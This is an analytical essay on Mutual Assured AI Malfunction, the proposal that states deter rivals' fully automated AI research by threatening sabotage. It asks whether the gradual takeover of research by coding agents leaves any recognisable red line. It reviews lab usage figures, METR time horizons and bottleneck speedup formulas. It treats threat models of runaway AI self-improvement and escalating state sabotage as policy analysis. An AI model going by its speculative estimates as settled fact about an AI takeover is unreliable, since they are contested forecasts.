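# Gradual automation of AI research by coding agents and the problem of a deterrence threshold

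## The proposal to deter fully automated AI research, and the objection to it

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states. A state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance through artificial intelligence threatens to disable the rival's project, and the rival holds back because it expects the state to follow through. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their leading example of a project worth deterring is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build their successors with no human doing or directing the work.

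AI systems have gradually taken over parts of AI research, which involves writing code, running experiments on large clusters of chips, reading the results and choosing what to try next. Early tools finished a line of code that a programmer had begun. Coding agents take a goal and then write, run and correct code over many steps without a person approving each one. Critics of MAIM argue that such a change includes no event that a government could name in advance as the trigger for an attack.

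### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means making an act less attractive by attaching a penalty to it. David Abecassis breaks deterrence into parts in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. The deterring state sets a red line, which is the boundary of an act it will not accept, and threatens to respond if its rival crosses that line. The rival has to believe that the state can carry out the threat and that it would. The rival may doubt that it would, because most responses worth fearing also hurt the state that makes them.

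The essay's example is the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with threats that include military intervention and severe economic harm. The United States deliberately leaves its response unclear, a policy called strategic ambiguity, but both governments would know whether a large-scale attack on the island had begun.

Strategists also distinguish denial from punishment. In deterrence by denial, a state makes a rival's act likely to fail, for instance by arming an ally to resist an invasion. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens to make the rival worse off even if the act succeeds, for instance through economic sanctions. MAIM begins as denial, because its basic threat is to sabotage the AI project itself.

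### MAIM as its authors state it

The case for MAIM starts from the claim that a state far ahead of the others in AI would threaten their survival. If it loses control of its systems, they may endanger everyone. If it keeps control, it may use them to develop weapons that no rival can counter, and perhaps to undo its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that the rivals will not wait for this to happen. Promises of good conduct would do little to reassure them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives the example of Russia, which would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful ends.

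This reasoning depends more on the gap between states than on the level any of them reaches. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state that reached superintelligence one week before its rival would not thereby become supreme. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. A modest lead may be bearable. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, puts China only about six months behind the United States and describes the pace of progress from 2022 to 2025 as digestible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that automated its research could stretch a short lead into an enormous one before anyone caught up. Fully automated research matters so much to the theory because it is the most plausible way for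 an ordinary lead to become decisive.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use "intelligence recursion" to mean "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". They imagine a developer with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. The developer then makes 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would supply the labour of a million researchers working around the clock, but they would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments, so progress would not be a million times faster.

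The objection is based on that definition, which contrasts an end point, research without people, with the practice of early 2025, when people did the research with help from AI. The definition has no category for anything in between, such as a laboratory where agents run nine out of ten experiments while a handful of people choose the directions.

The authors reject "artificial general intelligence" as a threshold because AI abilities arrive unevenly. A system might master calculus before it can drive a car, so nobody could say when general intelligence had arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a state which threatened sabotage over such an empty term would not shape its rivals' expectations. They regard a recursion as more definite because a state either is or is not carrying one out. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research"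 as an example of a red line. He adds that a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

The responses escalate in steps, from covert efforts to disrupt the threatening project, to open attacks on it, to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. By the last step, the aim has shifted from denying the rival its project to punishing the rival. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down. The proposal also leaves room for automated research later, in a calmer period when states would jointly supervise a slow recursion and share the results.

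The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without suffering a devastating reply. Under MAD a state responds to an attack, whereas under MAIM it moves first to stop a rival from finishing a project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, regards the difference as a serious defect. He argues that each side's assured ability to strike second kept the nuclear peace, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making the first strike the instrument of policy. A red line is also harder to set for prevention than for retaliation. A government that retaliates can wait for missiles to appear on its radar, but one that means to strike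 a research project before it succeeds needs a theory of what its rival is about to become.

### Seven conditions for a working threat

MIRI draws on the wider literature on deterrence, including Mazarr's earlier work, to produce a checklist against which to test MAIM. In slightly plainer words, the conditions are these:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
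2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out the threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits when it decides.

Gradual automation makes the first three conditions harder to meet. Conditions 4 to 7 concern the threat and the party that receives it. They raise hard questions, such as whether sabotage could do more than delay a determined state, but those questions would remain even if AI research became fully automated overnight.

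Condition 1 rules out a threshold that the rival can evade. A laboratory that keeps a few people in its research process, for safety or for show, while AI systems do everything else has not fully automated its research. If it still gains most of the speed that full automation would bring, it can build the lead that its rivals fear without crossing the threshold. Abecassis worries about timing. He considers fully automated research about as late as a threshold could be, because only a very short "breakout" distance separates accepted uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, from a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If they are right, the threshold leaves time to act, but a rival can still stop just short of it.

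The second condition is that a state must be able to tell from outside whether a rival has crossed the threshold, even if the rival doesn't want it to know. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres, which are the easiest things to observe, are unreliable guides to progress in AI.

Clear communication, condition 3, is separate from monitoring, and better monitoring does not provide it. If a government had a spy at every desk in the rival's laboratory and read every log, it would know exactly how much of the work AI systems did each week. But it might still be unable to say in which week the laboratory crossed the line, or to tell the rival beforehand how to recognise that week. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version of the MAIM proposal published in TIME for general readers,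 accepts that the rival has to know what it must not do. It says that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects will provoke retaliation.

### The objection from gradual automation

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised doubts about the trigger in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published on 13 March 2025, the same month as the proposal. They warned that it will be hard to know "when the critical moment of danger has arrived" in a rival's programme, a line Mazarr has since quoted. They feared that two governments, each watching the other for a moment that neither could define, would become nervous enough to start a war by mistake.

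In April, Abecassis of MIRI tied the difficulty to the automation of research in particular. He writes that progress towards self-improving AI is already under way, and that the speedup the best models give AI researchers "will increase smoothly over time". A state can therefore advance by salami slicing, taking steps each too small to justify the threatened response. He calls the lack of effective, clear and monitorable red lines the major issue with MAIM.

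Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI deterrence with nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work: a clear red line, visible attacks, identifiable attackers, an ability to retaliate that survives a first strike, retaliation that reliably succeeds, weapons that stay under their owner's control, and a shared understanding of all this. They judge that AI deterrence lacks the first three and the last, and they treat the others as uncertain. On the red line, they find no equivalent in AI development of an unmistakable "nuclear strike", and they ask where China is supposed to draw its line if the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually. They note that even building nuclear weapons crosses a fairly clear and visible line for countries that have agreed not to have them.

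Hendrycks and Khoja object that this test applies the standards of retaliation to MAIM, which does not rely on retaliation. Their objection is sound for several items on the list. A preventive attack can deter without anyone knowing for certain who carried it out, and it needs no arsenal that survives a first strike. But their reply does not solve the problem of the missing red line, since a state that plans to act early depends more on knowing when to act than one that plans to retaliate.

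Later writers have largely restated the objection. Delaney grants that self-accelerating AI research is the obvious candidate for a line but calls it "quite fuzzy and continuous". Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps". He argues that if no single step confers mastery, none is worth a war, and states should put their effort into resilience and mutual reassurance. On his view, gradual progress makes the threat less necessary as well as less workable. But the difficulty of drawing a line does not show that the threat is less necessary. A rival could reach complete dominance through small steps, and other states could have good reason to stop it without ever having a clear point at which to act.

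Put as an argument, the objection runs as follows:

1. AI systems are taking over AI research gradually, in many small steps.
2. No step on this path differs in kind from the step before it.
3. A credible threat needs a step that does differ in kind, so that both sides can recognise it as the trigger.
4. Therefore no state can make a credible threat against the full automation of AI research.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3, and premise 1 supports premise 2 but does not prove it. An aircraft gathers speed smoothly along a runway and still leaves the ground at a moment anyone can see. Someone who accepts that automation is gradual may likewise hold that it passes through a real break, perhaps when the last person leaves the process or when the research begins to accelerate on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that full automation is a distinct activity. They also reject premise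 3, arguing that states deter one another all the time without exact lines.

The conclusion applies only to deterring the automation of research, not to sabotage or to MAIM as a whole. A state might make threats over something else, such as the hardware that research requires. Delaney separates two claims that the original paper combined: a prediction that states will attack threatening AI projects, and a recommendation that they build a stable order on the threat of doing so. A frightened government can attack without first setting a threshold, but it cannot easily get the benefit of having warned its rival.

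Delaney, who helped to formulate the objection, does not consider it fatal. He puts the chance that China would come to expect near-total loss of power from an American superintelligence at about 70%. He puts the chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at about 60%, and lists the absence of clear red lines among the reasons it is not higher. He also gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM comes about, though all of these figures are one person's estimates.

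Of the premises, premise 1 is the one a record of events can best settle. That record has to cover both the automated share, which is the fraction of research work that AI systems do, and the speedup factor, which is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would if AI did none of that work. Abecassis's remark about a smooth increase is about the speedup factor. The history of coding tools is more direct evidence about the automated share, and the two need not rise together.

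## How coding tools moved from autocomplete to autonomous agents

AI research is largely programming, and the first AI tools laboratories used were ordinary programming tools. Following one research task through the successive tools shows how much of the work each took over. Suppose a researcher wants to test a change to the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model's internal numbers change at each of the many small steps of training. The rate normally falls during training, and the researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same data if the rate fell later.

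Epoch AI, a research group, divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the experiment, building the code and data, running the experiment, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, sorts their work into these phases. In the learning-rate test, the researcher has to pick the question, choose the size of the trial model and the number of runs, change the training program, start the runs on a cluster of chips, watch for failures, compare the results, and tell colleagues whether the idea is worth a larger trial.

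### From single lines to whole projects

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot used an OpenAI model trained on public code to guess what a programmer would type next. It could write a new function from a one-line comment, whereas older completion tools could only offer names already in the program. The programmer pressed a key to accept a suggestion or kept typing to ignore it. Individual programmers adopted Copilot first, and companies followed after GitHub began selling it in 2022.

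Line completion saves our researcher some typing. The researcher opens the file that sets the learning rate, describes its later decline in a comment and gets a plausible formula. The researcher still has to do everything else, including checking the formula and finding the other places in the program that depend on it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company, which makes the Claude models, wrote code and documents in those years much as they would have at any other technology company.

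Chat assistants came next, with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A programmer could now ask for code in plain language, or paste in an error message and ask what had gone wrong. The assistant could also help design experiments, for instance by suggesting how many runs a fair comparison needs. But it had access only to what the researcher pasted in and could not run anything, so the researcher had to copy text back and forth between the assistant and the program. Anthropic says its staff worked this way in 2023–2025, generating short snippets and copying them into text editors.

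These assistants spread quickly, but Anthropic's later figures show little effect from them. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's method of attributing lines to Claude has gaps and may have missed some code that people copied by hand. But output would probably have risen if chatbots had made the engineers much faster.

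Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, then gave models access to whole projects, and Copilot later did the same. The model proposes changes to several files at once, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. This suits the learning-rate test, because a new setting affects the training program, the configuration files, the script that starts the runs and the code that draws the charts. The researcher no longer has to find each place to edit and instead describes the change and reviews the edits, but still runs the program to find out whether it works.

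Anthropic's account of this history goes from chatbots to coding agents that write and edit code, "sometimes entire files", and then to autonomous agents that run code and delegate work. It has no separate stage for these editors, though another historian could reasonably count more stages or fewer. The products also overlapped, since Cursor and Copilot later added agents and kept line completion.

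### Agents that run their own code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent in May. Unlike earlier tools in the editor, a coding agent runs the program after an edit and reads the output, so it can correct its own mistakes without a person relaying the error message.

Our researcher can now ask an agent to add the later decline and compare it with the existing method on a small model. The agent changes the code and starts a short trial. If the trial crashes because an old configuration file lacks the new setting, the agent fixes the file and tries again. It then runs both versions and plots the results. The researcher checks whether both versions were trained on the same data and whether the difference between them is larger than the chance variation between runs.

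Anthropic says the first rise in its engineers' output, measured in lines of code merged per engineer, began in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025) reports that, in a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, people used Claude in about 60% of their work by the end of that year, up from 28% a year earlier.

Adoption was slower elsewhere. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The same article cites a study in *Science* that attributed about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub in the United States to AI.

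Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person still made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well. In the learning-rate test, a researcher who knows which comparisons tend to mislead can write one instruction that covers them all, while a novice has to correct the agent as it goes.

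### Groups of agents

By 2026 agents could work for hours and hand parts of a job to other agents. A researcher might ask them which of many learning-rate schedules works best. One agent divides up the candidates, others test them in parallel on small models, and together they drop the weak ones and propose variations on the strong ones. The researcher chooses the question and how to score the answers, then reads the agents' report and decides whether the best schedule is worth testing on a large model, which can cost far more than all the small runs combined.

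Anthropic published a real project of this kind in April 2026. The agents had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each team's score was how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment.

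People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A numerical score also makes a problem unusually easy to delegate to agents, because they can tell at every step whether they are improving. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that agents can design, build and run experiments, but it provides little evidence about whether they can choose which problems are worth working on.

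According to OpenAI, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the hours worked by human staff. The median researcher by agent use had used agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

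Agent hours measure use, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours that lead to a discovery. OpenAI also reports that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since its records began in January 2025, although the company had more chips by then too. Some teams had held regular sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, which OpenAI connects with staff reports that agents are good at troubleshooting research systems. One team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements.

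In January most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August they were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Agents still needed steering on longer jobs. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

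### What the laboratories count

The most widely quoted measure of automation is the share of code that AI writes. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Articles that autumn reported that this had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research doubted it in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, even if the forecast was taken to cover only Anthropic. In January 2026 a company spokesperson told Fortune that the figure was between 70% and 90%.

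Anthropic's May 2026 figure was that over 80% of the lines merged into its production code could be attributed to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which people often write for a single use and never merge. In October, Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

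If a rival government had chosen "AI writes 90% of the code" as its threshold, Anthropic could have crossed it in autumn 2025 or almost a year later, depending on whether experimental scripts count. The crossing also wouldn't have shown much about research, because a person who decides on an experiment and dictates it to an agent may write none of the code and still make every scientific choice.

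The quantity of code is an even weaker guide. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae reported a third-quarter figure of over 45 times the 2024 level, though the two sources may count code differently. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

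Success rates are a closer measure of what agents can do unaided. Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into trivial tasks, routine tasks, substantial tasks and open-ended problems, and tracks the success rate for each group from Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. A session counts as a success if a separate Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Over the year to May 2026, staff corrected Claude or took over from it less often, including on the hardest work. The largest reported gain was on open-ended problems, where the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May.

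One of those problems began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little other information. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. The absolute success rate deserves some caution because a Claude model judges success and changes in the mix of tasks can also affect the rate. Still, a rise from about 26% to 76% is too large for small changes in grading to explain.

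In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of automation in AI research itself, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It rates each kind of work on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works with no human intervention). At level 4 the AI leads, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator on over 90% of the work, and none of it had reached level 5.

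To produce the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The method covers much more of research than code share does, but it relies on a cut-off. When a task moves from just below level 4 to just above it, the led share rises even if the agent's part in the work has grown only a little. If many tasks cross together, a modest improvement in the agents could raise the index sharply.

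### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the longest record of capability across different models. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and then gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take people, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The newsletter Understanding AI describes one eight-hour task, which was to make a program for testing financial trades run faster on specialised chips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for eight hours.

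Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The pace varied within that period. Anthropic gives an earlier doubling time of about seven months and a recent one of about four. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or a tenfold rise each year.

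| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | about 2 seconds | Understanding AI |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 1.5 hours | Anthropic |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | Understanding AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
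| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

Between GPT-2 and GPT-6 Astra the horizon doubled about sixteen times. Models released close together often have similar horizons. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed METR's estimates at the time for three leading models released within a few months of one another: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The later figure for GPT-5 is about three hours, probably because METR revised its tasks, adding longer ones and removing some that were flawed.

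Horizon estimates are least precise for the strongest models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is consistent with the horizon continuing to double every four months, which would have brought it to nearly eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contained few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated their human completion times instead of measuring them.

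METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued, but mainly on work that a computer can check. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

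Performance in real workplaces lags further behind. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons derived from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These findings weaken any claim that a model with a one-week horizon can do a researcher's week of work. They weaken the evidence about how steadily models improve less, since a shorter horizon can still grow smoothly.

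Models may also be improving at research judgement, where people have kept their clearest advantage. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The gain from 51% to 64% therefore shows that models improved, but not that they have better research judgement than people.

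### The moments people took for a break

Many people who worked with coding agents felt that something changed around the end of 2025. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* quotes one expert, Becker, who thought in early 2026 that some of the extraordinary progress in software engineering had come "only in the past few months". In September, the programmer Willison (2026) called 2026 the year that engineering with agents took off at OpenAI and almost everywhere else.

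The laboratories' usage figures support them. Growth in Anthropic's output per engineer sped up for a second time in 2026, as models began to work alone for longer. The models' success rate on the company's open-ended problems nearly tripled between November 2025 and May 2026. The share of research work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter between February and August, a change that anyone inside the company would have noticed.

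Measured by capability, the turning point came much earlier. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model ability and found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. It also found a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Neither measure showed a sudden leap in ability. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

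People may delegate work only once an agent is reliable enough to be worth the trouble, which would explain the gap between these dates. An agent that fails at three in four open-ended problems takes up more of its user's time than it saves, while one that succeeds at three in four can take over much of the work. Use may therefore surge even while ability grows steadily. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR later assessed acceleration at Anthropic and found that other factors probably contributed more than AI to faster progress in late 2025.

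The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 could also be seen as a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that scores for public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. With Anthropic's internal models included, the scores show a sustained rise in pace instead. Companies release models at intervals, so outsiders can see a jump where the developer's own staff saw a series of smaller improvements.

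The date of the break depends on the measure. Capability began to rise faster in 2024, agents started to run code in 2025, engineers began to trust them with open-ended work around the turn of 2026, and OpenAI's agents first logged more hours than its researchers in June 2026. The evidence supports the objection's first premise, that AI systems are taking over research gradually, if "gradually" means in many small steps rather than slowly. Claude's share of leading roles at Anthropic, for example, rose by about 25 percentage points in half a year.

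Vendors sold these tools as help with programming, and none sold them as a way to automate AI research. GitHub marketed Copilot as a partner for programmers, and businesses with no interest in AI research buy the same coding agents that AI laboratories use. AI companies also adopted the tools for help with software, and their research changed as their staff found more tasks to delegate.

OpenAI came closest to announcing that automation had reached a distinct stage. In autumn 2025 it set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it declared the goal met. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI assessed the result itself, and its researchers had already been delegating such work for months. People still set the company's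 research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also intended to work under human supervision.

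## Whether gradual automation can still produce a sudden change

The objection's second premise is that no step towards full automation differs in kind from the one before. Automating in small steps does not guarantee this, because the tools' abilities, the share of work automated and the speed of AI progress can follow different curves. The tools' abilities and the automated share have risen in small steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share of new code at Google was 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% some months later.

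People who accept all these figures still disagree about the speed of progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, describes one camp that sees the beginning of a loop in which AI builds better AI, and another that sees ordinary tools, comparable to spreadsheets replacing paper. Both camps would expect the automated share to keep rising, so the share alone cannot show which is right.

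### The bottleneck formula

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a calculation that the processors can divide among themselves. The parts that must run one after another take as long as ever and soon account for most of the time. The same reasoning applies to a research project in which AI speeds up some of the work. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *k* times faster than people did, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of its original time, and the speedup factor is the inverse:

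speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person. If that AI did half the work on a project that used to take 100 days, people would still need 50 days for their half and the AI would need half a day, so the project would go about twice as fast. With 90% of the work automated, the project would take 10.9 days, a speedup of about 9. With 99% automated, it would take just under two days, a speedup of about 50. With everything automated, it would take one day, a speedup of 100.

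Automating the first 90% of the work therefore multiplies the speed by 9, and automating the last 10% multiplies it by another 11. Automating the final percentage point alone doubles the speed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues conclude in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that, with current systems, even a hundredfold speedup of the work AI can do would have little effect on the overall pace while many bottlenecks remain. If Claude instantly completed the 26% of research work it leads at Anthropic, the formula would give an overall speedup of only 1.35 times.

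The best argument for a deterrence threshold at full automation is the jump in speed when the last of the work is automated. Hendrycks and Khoja say that full automation is a distinct activity, and the formula supports this. A laboratory that has automated 98% of its work runs about 34 times as fast as before, while one that has automated all of it runs 100 times as fast. A state could reasonably fear the second laboratory even if it tolerated the first.

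Two laboratories might have the same staff, chips and agents, and one might still progress three times as fast because its people had stopped approving each choice of experiment. Telling them apart would be very hard, because a difference of two percentage points in automation is far smaller than the uncertainty in a measure such as Anthropic's figure of 70% to 90% for AI-written code.

How abruptly research speeds up also depends on how a laboratory automates the last few percent of the work. If it starts at 90% and automates one more percentage point each month, its speedup climbs from 9 to 50 over nine months, then doubles in the tenth. If it instead halves the remaining human work every few months, its speedup rises from 9 to 17, then 29, then 45, without any jump. The second path is more plausible if the last tasks are the hardest, and research tasks vary a great deal in difficulty.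 OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

The size of the jump also depends on *k*. If AI worked only three times as fast as people, going from 98% to 100% automation would raise the speedup from 2.9 to 3, and nobody would have much reason to put a red line there.

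### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's formula was meant for a fixed calculation, but a laboratory's list of tasks changes as tasks become easier. Researchers with agents run experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. This extra work raises the share of research that AI does, but it replaces no human work and may yield few discoveries. For the formula to hold, *f* has to be the share of the original work that AI automates, weighted by the time it took people. The share of code that AI writes is a poor substitute. If coding took up a quarter of a research project, automating all of it could speed up the project by a third at most.

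Experiments also need chips and time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a project spends a tenth of its time waiting for such runs. Automating all the human work then speeds the project up by a factor of 9.2 instead of 100, and automating 98% of it already gives a factor of 7.9. The last few percent matter much less because the chips are now the bottleneck.

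Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the wait for training runs and experiments could shrink, because better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a chip shortage would prevent runaway progress if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody has established that they do.

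The third complication is what people do with the time they save. The formula assumes they spend it on the remaining work, which is realistic for one researcher who moves from project to project. A laboratory of specialists has to retrain or replace some of them first, so for a while it may gain less than the formula predicts. But people with fewer tasks may do them better. The newsletter Import AI predicts that people will improve the quality of work that AI has not yet fully taken over.

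A laboratory may also be able to make up for scarce human work with more machine work. If its people lack the time to pick the ten best experiments, it might run a thousand mediocre ones. Amdahl's formula rules out such substitution. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for it with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At σ = 0, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage in another, and substitution becomes easier as σ rises towards 1. If a share *f* of tasks were automated and AI labour were unlimited, research could reach at most (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people achieve alone. With 90% of tasks automated, this ceiling is 10 at σ = 0, the same as Amdahl's, and about 370 at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for AI research.

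The table compares the three calculations. In the last column AI supplies 100 times as much research labour as the human staff, and σ is 0.61.

| Automated share of human work | Bottleneck formula, *k* = 100 | Same, with a tenth of project time spent waiting for chips | With substitution between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 68 |
| 98% | 34 | 7.9 | 100 |
| 99% | 50 | 8.5 | 101 |
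| 100% | 100 | 9.2 | 101 |

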